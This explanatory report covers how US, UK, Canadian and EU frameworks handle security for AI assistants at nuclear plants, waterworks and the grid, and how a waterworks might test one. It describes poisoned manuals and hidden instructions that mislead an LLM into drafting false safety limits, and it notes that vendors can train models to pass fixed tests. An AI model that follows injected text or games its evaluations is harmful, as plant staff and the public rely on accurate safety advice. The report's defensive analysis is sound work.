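In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. Of the several proposals that followed, only the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, affects cybersecurity. It would keep the basic duty in 10 CFR 73.54 and add no requirements for AI, but it would change many of the rules surrounding that duty.

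The largest change is to Guide 5.71. The NRC would cut about 19% of the guide's controls, or roughly 28 if the total is 147, to focus on safety and security over "general cybersecurity hygiene". The notice doesn't list the controls that would be cut. The choice could matter for AI, because a document store depends on limits on who can alter its files, and such limits are ordinary hygiene. The cut would not by itself change the plans of the 54 plants that used NEI 08-09. A draft of the revised guide, dated 23 June, appears in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

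The proposal would also end the separate system for reporting cyberattacks to the NRC. Section 73.77 currently requires plants to report certain attacks that harmed a protected function or could have done so, though no plant has ever made a report under it. Under the proposal, plants would use the general systems for reporting safety and security events, depending on which function the attack affected. If a planner catches the false bearing limit before anyone acts on it, the plant might have nothing to report under either arrangement, so other plants with the same manual might never hear of it.

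Developers of new reactors would be able to choose between 10 CFR 73.54 and a newer rule, section 73.110, which the NRC wrote for advanced designs. The newer rule is based on consequences, so a plant must protect against cyberattacks that could lead to a radiation release above set limits or defeat its physical security. This looks narrower than the "associated with" wording in 73.54, and a plant could more easily leave out a document assistant. But under the NRC's guide to the newer rule, the plant analyzes attack scenarios from the whole facility down to individual systems, and a careful analyst could trace one of those scenarios back to an altered manual.

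The NRC would also change how staff can use safeguards information, the protected details of how a plant defends itself. They may currently store it only on computers with no network connection, which keeps it out of any shared AI tool. Under the change, they could view it from networked computers through a tightly controlled remote desktop. This wouldn't permit an AI assistant to read the files, but it would relax the physical separation that now makes such access impossible.

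The NRC took comments on the proposal until 27 July 2026. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a rule on using government test data as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had finalised under the order. This suggests that the security proposal was still pending. A separate 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing, covered in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026), does not list Part 73, which contains the cyber rules, among the parts it would amend.

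### Principles from the US, UK and Canada

The clearest official statement about attacks on AI at nuclear plants is in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The paper sorts AI systems by how much harm their failure could cause and how autonomous they are.

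| | People make or assist the decision | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could have a significant effect** | Region three, such as tools that help design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI that optimises control or protection |

A document assistant that helps plan maintenance on the cooling pump belongs in region three, even though it controls nothing. The regulators say that a hidden error in this region could significantly affect safety, so the plant needs a robust way to verify the output before using it. They add that AI systems deployed at several reactors could share a common fault. Under US cyber rules, the same assistant might not count as a critical digital asset.

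One of the paper's examples shows how AI can harm a reactor indirectly. An AI tool analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the extra shutdowns strain the reactor's protection systems. The example involves no attacker, but an attacker could produce the same result by altering the records.

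The regulators expect "novel ways in which AI behaviour can be altered by malicious activity", including through training data. They think AI probably offers attackers more routes than conventional software. They suggest monitoring for attempted manipulation and using conventional software to limit what the AI can output. They doubt that testing can provide much assurance for most AI systems, and say nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail.

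These principles fit the risk better than the US scope test does, but they aren't binding. The paper begins with a disclaimer that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. It sets no threshold for the "robust" verification it calls for, and the regulators didn't expect AI standards specific to the nuclear industry in the near future.

### British and international practice

The ONR expects each operator to show that it controls its own risks. The joint paper illustrates this approach with an AI system that helps control-room staff make decisions. No standard covers such a system, so the operator would gather the standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, find where they don't fit, and propose ways to reduce the remaining risk. The approach gives a regulator grounds to ask about a document assistant without first deciding whether it is a critical digital asset.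 The quality of the answer depends heavily on how well the operator understands attacks on AI.

The ONR has also commissioned advice for operators from the security company Dragos. In *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom’s Civil Nuclear Sector*, Benjamin and Hoff (2025) warn that adopting AI brings its own risks, and that AI and outside components may move a plant's data to organisations with weaker controls. They say plants will find it harder to rely on isolation as their main defence, and recommend putting more effort into detecting and recovering from attacks.

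That shift would help against a poisoned manual, which isolation doesn't stop, but some of their specific measures would not. Monitoring traffic between office and plant networks, for example, can reveal an intruder but not a false sentence in a manual, which produces no unusual traffic.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance that national regulators can adopt. The joint paper lists four IAEA publications on computer security, dated from 2018 to 2022, covering nuclear security in general, plant facilities, control systems and the supply chain. The IAEA's basic method is to group computer systems into zones and protect each zone according to the importance of its functions. Guide 5.71 does much the same with its levels, because the NRC drew on the latest IAEA guidance when it revised the guide in 2023. All four publications came out before nuclear plants began using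 LLM assistants. Their advice on suppliers still applies to the companies that provide manuals and models, but zones have the same limitation as levels when a person carries false information from one zone to another.

Other international work concentrates on how to use AI rather than on how it could be attacked. For example, the NRC and its French and German counterparts are developing a framework for regulators who use language-processing software. It includes a US case study on classifying reports of events at plants.

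### Whether the existing framework is adequate

The NRC considers its framework "generally sufficient to accommodate AI", with some areas that need clearer guidance. That wording was still on its website in September 2026. Dennis, the NRC data scientist who presented the nine options, had earlier said that the regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The industry wants to keep that flexibility, and NEI argued for it at a public workshop in September 2024. Companies at the workshop also asked for "sandboxes" in which they and the NRC could try out AI together, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

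A good argument for this view is that rules that set goals don't go out of date each time somebody invents an attack. A rule that listed specific AI attacks in 2023 would already look outdated. If a plant put a generative model in the pump's controller, the controller would still be a critical digital asset, and the plant would have to protect it against prompt injection just as it does against a stolen password.

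In June 2026 the inspector general's office also called the NRC's cyber inspection programme "fundamentally robust and adaptive". It based this on factors such as trained inspectors, contact with industry and lessons from earlier visits, which aren't evidence that the controls work on AI. The same audit found that the cybersecurity guidance lacks clarity and that plants and inspectors interpret it differently, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether an unfamiliar kind of software is in scope.

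There is little published criticism aimed specifically at AI security. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)*, a page of online research notes, lists eight gaps in the NRC's framework for AI systems that advise plant staff. The items it lists as missing include AI cybersecurity guidance, a method for validating LLMs, and a process for judging whether two models differ enough to check each other. The list is sensible, but the page has no official standing.

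Better-known critics have concentrated on the proposed security reforms. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the June proposal would dramatically weaken protection against terrorists, and that its aim is "simply to save reactor owners money". The NRC itself estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC (2026) press release that the changes focus on credible risks "without compromising security". The dispute is mostly about guards, barriers and drills, with little discussion of AI.

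The strongest evidence against the NRC's confidence that Guide 5.71 covers these attacks comes from the agency itself. Its working group ranked leaving everything unchanged among the less desirable options. Its May tender said that AI would "potentially require new cybersecurity regulatory guidance" and sought a contractor to look for gaps, which would be unnecessary if the agency were sure the guide was sufficient.

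The NRC is probably right about AI inside a critical system, where a flexible rule already applies. Its position is weaker on the tools that plants have actually bought, because flexibility in how to protect an asset doesn't help if the plant has decided that its AI assistant doesn't count as one.

### What is missing

A US plant that wanted to assess its document assistant today would have to work out the following for itself:

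1. A test of scope for software that affects protected equipment only through what people read, including whether a false work order can count as a "direct" effect.
2. Rules for the document store on who may add or change a manual, how staff confirm its contents with the manufacturer, and whether a searchable copy gets the same protection as the official record.
3. Controls written for prompt injection, poisoned data and backdoors.
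4. A test standard that specifies the attacks, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate, and requires new tests after each model update.
5. A requirement that whoever reviews an AI-drafted instruction for safety equipment checks the important values against a source the assistant did not supply.
6. A way to assess a tool that many plants share, since NRC inspectors examine one site at a time and a fault in NIVA could mislead staff across the fleet.
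7. A duty to report false outputs that may come from an attack, even when staff catch them in time, so that other plants can search for the same document.
8. An inspection sample that includes AI tools the plant has left off its list of critical digital assets.

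## Assessment frameworks for the grid, water and other sectors

Water and power companies can choose from more frameworks for assessing an AI assistant than nuclear plants can, but most are voluntary. The North American grid rules and the European Union's AI Act are legally binding, but both leave out many tools that only give advice.

### What nine agencies advise

The most directly relevant framework is the guidance on AI in OT that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from allied countries published on 3 December 2025. It sets out four principles for operators in every sector and covers predictive models, LLMs and agents. The guidance is voluntary, so inspectors will not ask operators for evidence that they followed it.

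| Principle | What the agencies ask of an operator |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn its particular risks, check that the supplier designed it securely, and keep staff able to work without it |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Compare AI with simpler technology, protect plant data, and question vendors |
| Establish governance and assurance | Decide who is responsible, carry out audits, and test away from live equipment |
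| Embed oversight and failsafes | Log inputs and outputs, involve people in critical decisions, and plan for the AI to fail |

Under the second principle, an operator should ask whether an established technology would do the job. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) advises adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. At the waterworks, an engineer could check every bearing limit against the manufacturers' manuals and put the results in a table, so that the planner could look up the limit without an LLM.

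The agencies also list ten risks, with their likely effects on a plant.

| Risk | The agencies' concern |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attackers can manipulate data, models or software to produce wrong results or get past safeguards |
| Data quality | Poor sensor data makes a model less accurate, and a central data store helps attackers plan |
| Drift | The process changes until the model's training no longer matches it |
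| Explainability | Staff can't see why a model gave an answer, so errors take longer to diagnose |
| Operators' workload | False alarms distract people or cause needless downtime |
| Compliance | An operator may struggle to produce the audit trail that a regulator requires |
| Dependency | Staff miss what the AI misses and lose manual skills |
| Interoperability | AI and older equipment may use different protocols or data formats |
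| Complexity | A more complicated system is harder to troubleshoot |
| Reliability | Models can invent facts and may not be fit to make critical decisions alone |

Only the cybersecurity entry is mainly about attackers, but an attack can exploit several of the other weaknesses. For example, an altered data sheet does more harm if staff depend on the assistant and can't see where its 110 °C figure came from.

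CISA and its partners give their strongest warning in the guidance's entry on reliability, where they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. They base this on the models' unreliability, so it applies even without an attack. The warning clearly rules out letting an LLM set the trip point on the pump's protective switch, but it applies less clearly to the maintenance assistant. A planner who copies the assistant's figure of 110 °C into a work order has formally made the decision, so an operator could follow the wording and still let an LLM determine a safety limit.

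### Pushing data out, and questioning vendors

The agencies' main design advice is to push data out of the OT network instead of giving the AI standing access to that network. At the waterworks, the historian would regularly copy its readings to a staging server outside the control network. The server would log each transfer, and the AI would read only the copy. An attacker who took over the AI would have no open connection to the PLC. The agencies also accept a broker, an intermediate system that passes on only the data or summaries the AI needs.

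This design protects the PLC well, but not the planner who reads the AI's advice. For passive tools like this, CISA suggests putting recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. That would help if the process includes a check against an independent source.

Operators should also demand more from vendors. The agencies suggest contracts that describe a product's AI features, list its software components, specify where its models run, and give the operator a way to turn the AI off. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice. This duty is broader than that of ordinary vulnerability notices, which mostly report flaws in code. For example, a vendor that found its assistant repeating false limits from doctored data sheets would have to warn every customer whose contract included this requirement.

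### One mention of prompt injection

The body of the guidance mentions prompt injection only in its table of risks, which refers readers to three chapters. One gives general advice on secure development and purchasing, and another covers connecting AI to OT networks. The third, on testing, mostly advises operators on where to test. They should start on simple test systems, move to realistic equipment that isn't running the plant, and only then try the AI in production. None of the three specifies which injections to try, how often to try them or what success rate should stop a purchase.

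The agencies recommend red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also recommend ATLAS, a catalogue by the nonprofit MITRE of attacks on AI. An experienced security team could build a good test from these, but a waterworks with one IT employee probably could not.

The agencies give a fictional example in which an operator considers an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system should reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and its data collection should use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. The agencies set no target for how well it should resist manipulation. The only risk they mention in the example is that the operator replaces equipment too early, although an attacker would more likely want the system to miss a failure.

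### NIST's frameworks

The guidance refers operators to the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. To apply the framework's four functions to the maintenance assistant, the waterworks would put someone in charge of the assistant (govern), write down who relies on its answers and what could go wrong (map), test it (measure), and decide which risks to reduce or accept (manage). No outside body checks the results, so the operator decides how much evidence is enough.

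In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to tools such as LLMs. Its more than 200 suggested actions include red teaming with prompt injection. This is more specific than the joint guidance, but NIST doesn't supply test attacks or set an acceptable success rate for them.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its framework for public comment, under the name "SI Risk Management Framework". SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST is adopting because of a September executive order. NIST also uses the term for ordinary generative AI, so the new name doesn't exclude a document assistant from the framework.

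Two further profiles are closer to the needs of infrastructure operators, but neither is finished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). According to NIST, the draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the part on securing AI systems deals directly with the weaknesses that an operator's own assistant creates. The comment period closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May. In November, NIST's page for the profile still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

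The other is a profile for critical infrastructure, which *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed in April. It is meant to help operators tell suppliers what they need from an AI system, and to emphasise rigorous testing and resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life. One example is a "deterministic" diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials and gives reasons that an auditor can trace. An LLM would have trouble meeting this description because it can give different answers to the same question. The profile is still a plan, and NIST is asking operators where practical guidance is missing.

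NIST has also begun work that a future test would need. In November 2026, it published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, with definitions and countermeasures, to inform later standards (NIST, 2026). Tests need agreed definitions because their results depend on them, as the two scoring methods in the INFUSE benchmark showed. NIST also took comments until October on the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a draft method for evaluating AI systems in general.

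AI has been less prominent in NIST's main guide to OT security. Before the current revision, NIST proposed new or expanded guidance on AI, machine learning and other technologies. But the September announcement of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) lists additions on water systems, network monitoring and other subjects without mentioning AI, which suggests that any new material on it is limited.

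### Zones and security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Different parts apply to the companies that own, install or make the equipment. The standards are voluntary, but customers often write them into contracts, and independent laboratories certify products against them.

An owner begins by deciding which equipment the assessment covers, then divides it into zones with similar security needs and identifies the connections between them. After assessing the risks, the owner gives each zone a target security level based on the attacker it should resist:

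| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | An attacker like those at level 3, but with extensive resources |

Each level requires features such as stronger logins and tighter limits on data flow. The evidence consists of documents and tests showing that the equipment has those features, so a level does not measure how often attacks succeed.

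These levels fit prompt injection poorly because hiding text in a data sheet takes little money or skill. An attacker at level 2 could mislead an assistant in a zone that meets every requirement for level 3, since the attacker doesn't have to defeat a login or break into a connection. The waterworks might also leave the assistant out of the assessment because it runs on the business network and controls nothing.

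Two requirements would help if the assistant became an agent. A control system must check the form and content of inputs that directly affect its actions, and it must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. An engineer can apply the first requirement to a pump-speed command by setting an allowed range, but can't set one for every sentence in a supplier's PDF.

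The part for product makers requires a threat model and security tests, including penetration tests. A careful vendor would add prompt injection to the threat model of an LLM product and test for it. However, the standard predates today's LLMs and doesn't require that test.

### The grid's fifteen-minute test

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for companies that run the high-voltage grid. The standards become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Auditors ask for records such as lists of who has access, patch reviews and approved changes.

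Nearly all the standards predate generative AI and do not address it, according to Energy Central. An AI tool is therefore in scope only if the equipment it runs on meets the general definitions. The main test is whether the loss or misuse of a device would affect the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes.

An assistant that drafts maintenance orders would normally fail this test, even if a false order damaged a transformer months later. An assistant that recommends switching actions in a control room is a less clear case. An operator could act on a false recommendation within minutes, which favours including the assistant. The company could reply that the operator affects the grid and the assistant only supplies text. US nuclear rules are similarly unclear about indirect effects.

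Companies rate the systems in scope as high, medium or low impact, and apply far fewer controls to the low-impact ones. NERC (2026) reports that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the high and medium categories. An AI tool connected to that equipment might face only basic controls.

Another gap in the rules on changes is that a company's change process might never detect an update to an AI model. For higher-impact systems, a company keeps a baseline of software versions, open network ports and security patches, and must authorise any change from it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model and change a tool's behaviour without altering anything in the baseline. CIP also requires a plan for supplier risks, covering matters such as how vendors disclose known vulnerabilities, but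 a vendor doesn't have to name the base model in its product.

New CIP standards take a long time. FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified standards in March to deal with virtualization, which lets one physical computer act as several. Data centres had used it widely since the 2000s. Rules for LLMs may come faster, but this precedent isn't encouraging. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, summarised by the American Public Power Association, is not binding.

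### Lighter duties for US waterworks

American waterworks have no equivalent of CIP. A 2018 federal law requires waterworks that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to computers and automated systems. They certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so but don't submit the assessment. The law doesn't specify any test for AI. In 2023 the EPA tried to have state inspectors check waterworks' cybersecurity, but it withdrew the policy after several states challenged it in court.

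Some proposals for binding rules leave out local utilities, even after this year's attacks. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes an industry coalition's plan for a mandatory baseline. The coalition cited attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, but the rules would apply only to operational technology (OT) owned by federal agencies.

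### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers the companies that sell AI systems in the EU and the organisations that use them. Its strictest duties for infrastructure apply to AI intended as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Broadly, a safety component performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. The act's preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

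The seller of such a system must manage its risks, test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The system must resist attempts to manipulate it. The act requires measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This is closer to a mandatory test for manipulated outputs than anything in the other frameworks, but the seller chooses the thresholds. In the infrastructure category, the seller also checks its own compliance, with no review by an outside body.

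Operators must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A false bearing limit that a planner catches in time would probably not count as a serious incident.

The waterworks' assistant might well not count as a safety component, because the category depends on the system's intended use. A vendor that sells a document-search tool can reasonably argue that it didn't intend the tool to protect a pump. If the waterworks then used the tool to set trip points, it could take on the vendor's duties, because under the act, anyone who gives a system a new high-risk purpose counts as its provider. A small operator might not realise that it had become the provider.

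These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure uses. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. Detailed test methods will most likely appear in those standards. A system on the market before the new date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so operators could be using untested systems well after 2027.

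Since August 2025, the act has also required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on them. This helps the assistant's vendor learn about the base model, but it doesn't guarantee that the waterworks will see the same information.

### The frameworks compared

The table separates requirements from recommendations, since a voluntary framework can't require anything by itself.

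| Framework | Binding? | Covers advisory tools? | Requires tests for manipulated outputs? | Requires disclosure of the supplier's model? | Numerical pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | No | Yes | No; recommends red teaming | No; advises operators to demand details | No |
| NIST AI framework and generative AI profile | No | Yes | No; suggests red teaming that includes prompt injection | No; suggests reviewing suppliers | No |
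| NIST Cyber AI Profile | No; still a draft | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIST infrastructure profile | No; still a plan | Yes, as planned | No; plans to emphasise testing | No; mentions AI bills of materials | No |
| IEC 62443 | Only through contracts or other rules | Only if the owner includes them | Requires security tests of products, but none specific to LLMs | No | No; uses four levels |
| NERC CIP | Yes, for the high-voltage grid | Rarely; depends on the 15-minute test | No | No | No |
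| EU AI Act, infrastructure category | Yes, from December 2027 | Only if they are safety components | Partly; the seller chooses the tests | Partly; mainly to the product's vendor | No; the seller sets thresholds |

The voluntary frameworks cover the AI assistants that operators are buying, while the binding ones mostly cover equipment and software closer to the physical process. An operator could therefore comply with every applicable law without ever testing whether a false data sheet can change its work orders.

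### Why the agencies may have avoided fixed tests

The agencies don't explain why they left out a test for prompt injection, but they had reasons to keep the guidance general. CISA notes that technical standards for AI are changing quickly and that the current international ones mostly suit office IT. The guidance also has to cover dams, railways and waterworks, and no single pass mark would suit all their tools.

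Fixed tests also go out of date quickly, and vendors can train their models to pass them. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, known attacks rarely succeeded, but in coding tasks an attacker that learned from its failures often succeeded through an older model in the same product. A certificate based only on the known attacks could have given a buyer false confidence.

Safety engineers already use numerical pass marks for some equipment. Under the standard IEC 61508, a protective function at safety integrity level 2 must fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. Such limits work because engineers can estimate how often switches and relays fail at random. But attackers look for inputs that make an AI model fail, so a failure rate measured last year may not hold this year. Testers could still use a common method if they update the attacks in it rather than rely on a permanent list.

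### What this costs a small utility

General principles suit a large power company, which can hire people to turn them into tests and can negotiate with vendors. A small waterworks has to accept standard contract terms, so it is unlikely to get the disclosures that the joint guidance recommends. Radanliev and colleagues call for governance that adapts to new technology and to each sector, which would leave less of this work to individual operators.

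Without a common test, small utilities also can't combine their results. Suppose the waterworks tries 50 injections on its assistant and none succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level, because

(1 − 0.058)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.05.

If 100 utilities with the same product each made 50 unsuccessful attacks, the combined 5,000 attacks would lower that upper limit to about 0.06%. They could combine the results only if they had tested the same version in the same way and agreed on what counted as a success. Repeating the same 50 attacks at every utility would add much less information than trying new ones.

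The advice on failsafes is also harder for a small operator to follow. The joint guidance recommends being able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), The IT Nerd describes a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A waterworks can switch off a document assistant and go back to its paper manuals, but an operator that has let an agent run its pumps may not have enough trained people to run them manually for a week.

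## Design limits and tests that reduce the risk

Waterworks staff can assess their maintenance assistant themselves, although no official framework covers how to test it. The assessment below is for a version whose only tool saves the work orders it drafts. The figures for the plant are illustrative.

### Starting from the worst physical result

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed an assessment method called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. A plant's staff first choose the events they most need to prevent. They then map the equipment, people and information each event depends on, and work out how an attacker could cause it. Finally, they change the plant so that each event can't happen or does less harm. They assume throughout that a skilled attacker will get into the network.

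Staff at the waterworks identify two unacceptable events, an overdose of chlorine in the drinking water and the loss of both main pumps at once. A single burnt-out bearing is expensive but not unacceptable, because the standby pump takes over.

A false work order could contribute to either event. An order with the wrong calibration value for the chlorine pump could cause an overdose within hours, so the waterworks decides that the assistant won't draft orders for dosing equipment. This restriction affects little of the assistant's work, because few orders concern that equipment.

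The main pumps account for much of the planners' work, so they stay in scope. In the worst credible case, the town loses water pressure, and contaminated groundwater could then seep into the pipes. The false greasing interval of 12 months would cause this by wearing out both pumps at the same time, because the tank holds 12 hours of water and new bearings take three days to arrive. The case is credible because it requires only one altered data sheet and two orders that nobody corrects.

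Staff can reduce much of this risk without changing the assistant. If they keep spare bearings in stock, they can repair a pump in eight hours, before the tank runs dry. They can also set the standby pump's greasing interval from a separate source, so that one false document doesn't affect both pumps.

An assessment that starts from consequences includes the assistant even though it controls nothing, whereas the grid's 15-minute test would normally exclude it. But the method needs people who know the process well, and they have time to analyse only a few events, so slow, minor damage may get little attention.

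### Who can write to what the assistant reads

Staff next list everything that reaches the model and everyone who could alter it.

| What the assistant reads | Who can write to it | What the waterworks changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and data sheets | Suppliers, distributors, translators, filing clerks, or an intruder using one of their accounts | Staff get manuals for important equipment directly from the manufacturer |
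| Old work orders | Planners, technicians and the assistant itself | Only orders that an engineer has checked go into the store |
| Fault reports and alarm comments | Anyone on shift, including contractors | The assistant may quote them but takes no limits or intervals from them |
| Standing instructions, connectors and the model | The vendor and its suppliers | The vendor locks the versions and gives notice of changes |
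| The planner's question | Any employee, or someone with an employee's password | Logins need a second factor |

The assistant can write to the same records it searches. If it stores an order containing a false limit, a later search can return that order and appear to confirm the limit.

The assistant's output can change a draft, which can affect what a technician does at the pump, including how they set the bearing's trip switch. The output can also affect which parts the company buys. The assistant cannot directly change the PLC's program.

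Staff then look for barriers that don't depend on the same documents. The trip switch is one if no order drafted by the assistant can change its setting. A monthly vibration reading is another, and it should reveal a badly greased bearing before the bearing fails. The planner is an independent barrier only when checking against a source the assistant did not supply.

### Six limits, from strongest to weakest

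The strongest limits work whatever the text says, and the weakest depend on a person or a model interpreting it correctly.

If no network path leads from the assistant to the pump, an attacker who fully controls the assistant's output still can't use it to send the pump a command. A technician can still follow false advice when working on the pump, and a thief can still search the document store. The assistant also can't see the pump's current condition, so planners have to type in readings themselves.

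Operators should check that their OT systems are actually separated from the rest of the network. A Forescout analysis found that only 13% of OT network segments are fully isolated, and that OT devices often share segments with other company equipment (Kovacs, 2026). John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told The IT Nerd that operators can't separate some old systems from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. New equipment can also be hard to isolate. CISA notes that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection.

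**One-way data flow.** The historian can send out the pump's readings through a one-way device. The assistant can then suggest greasing a bearing that has begun to run warm, but a person must make any change. The assistant can still give false advice, and attackers could manipulate it through the exported data. Alarm comments, for example, are free text and could contain hidden instructions. The waterworks can reduce this risk by exporting only numbers and fixed codes.

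**Fixed bounds on values.** An engineer enters each machine's limits in a table, working from the manufacturer's originals, and ordinary software rejects any draft that doesn't match. It is safer still for the software to copy the limit from the table into the order, so that the model never writes it. An attacker who changes the data sheet to 110 °C then can't get that value into the order. The table doesn't catch a missing precaution or a harmful value that it allows, and anyone who can edit the table can bypass this protection. Entering six values for each of 200 machines would take an engineer 100 hours at five minutes a value.

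**Narrow permissions.** The assistant's account can read the store and save a draft, but it can't issue the draft, edit the table of limits or send email. This stops hidden instructions from triggering other actions, but the draft can still be wrong. The planner also has to do a few steps that an agent with broader permissions could have done.

**Human approval.** CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision. Human approval can stop almost any kind of error, including a missing precaution, but the life-support experiments showed that people often accept plausible advice. The waterworks could have planners look up the limit in the original manual and enter it before they see the draft. This should be harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "approve", though the design would need its own test. If each order takes two minutes,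 checking 30 orders would take an hour of staff time a day.

**Filters** are useful against known attacks and need little staff time when false alarms are rare. They come last because new wording can get past them, and they have almost nothing to detect when a false number appears in an ordinary sentence.

The waterworks can combine all six, but a weak limit can't replace a strong one. Approval and filters would have to stop every bad command if the assistant could change the pump's speed, but they only have to improve its drafts if it has no connection to the pump.

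### What 300 failed attacks can establish

The staff now build a copy of the document store and plant false text in it. Some documents contain hidden corrections, some show a false number, and others contain text meant to make the assistant leave out a precaution. A tester then asks the questions planners normally ask. An attack succeeds if the finished draft contains the false value or leaves out the precaution, but a warning that quotes the false value doesn't count. The tester also runs clean documents, because a model that often gets limits wrong without any attack is unsuitable too.

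Suppose the staff try 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the staff can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of attacks. The last column assumes that the true rate is at the upper bound and that planners use 50 hostile documents a year, each once.

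| Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Fifty hostile documents a year is pessimistic for a small waterworks, which may go years without receiving one. The true success rate could also be far below the upper bound. But even if all 300 test attacks fail, the chance of a false draft in a year with fifty hostile documents could still be roughly 40%. If one test attack succeeded, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6%.

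The planners need a test as well. With their agreement, a colleague slips 20 drafts containing false limits into their work and removes any the planners approve before those drafts reach a technician. If the planners catch all 20, the upper bound on their miss rate is about 14%. Multiplying the two upper bounds gives about 0.14% per document, or a 7% chance that at least one false limit gets past the planners in 50 documents. Confidence in this combined figure is somewhat below 95% because both estimates could be wrong. The planners may also be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested.

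These calculations assume that the attacks are independent. If the 300 attacks are 10 ideas with 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the staff have in effect run only 10 tests, and the upper bound is about 26%. Running the same document 300 times has a similar problem, because it measures how consistently the assistant handles that document and reveals little about how it handles others.

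### Why the result doesn't last

If a test uses each attack once, a 1% success rate could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the successful wording by practising on a copy of the model can put it in every document and succeed almost every time.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks underestimates the risk from an attacker who adapts, as Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 showed. The testers choose the attacks in advance, whereas a capable attacker discards the ones that fail. The waterworks can get a more realistic estimate by giving a tester several days to study the assistant and revise the attacks. Each attempt then depends on the last, so the results don't give a simple upper bound on the success rate. The number of hours the tester needed for the first success is a more useful measure.

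The upper bound no longer applies after a model update because the 300 attacks were run on a different system. The new version may resist all of them and fail on another that the old version resisted. Changes to the standing instructions, the search software or the filters can have the same effect. Repeating the old attacks is a sensible first check, but the vendor may have trained the new version on them. The waterworks should keep some attacks secret and replace part of the set each time. If the vendor releases an update before anyone can test it, planners can write the orders themselves and use the assistant only to find documents until the tests are finished.

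### Where laboratory tests and plants differ

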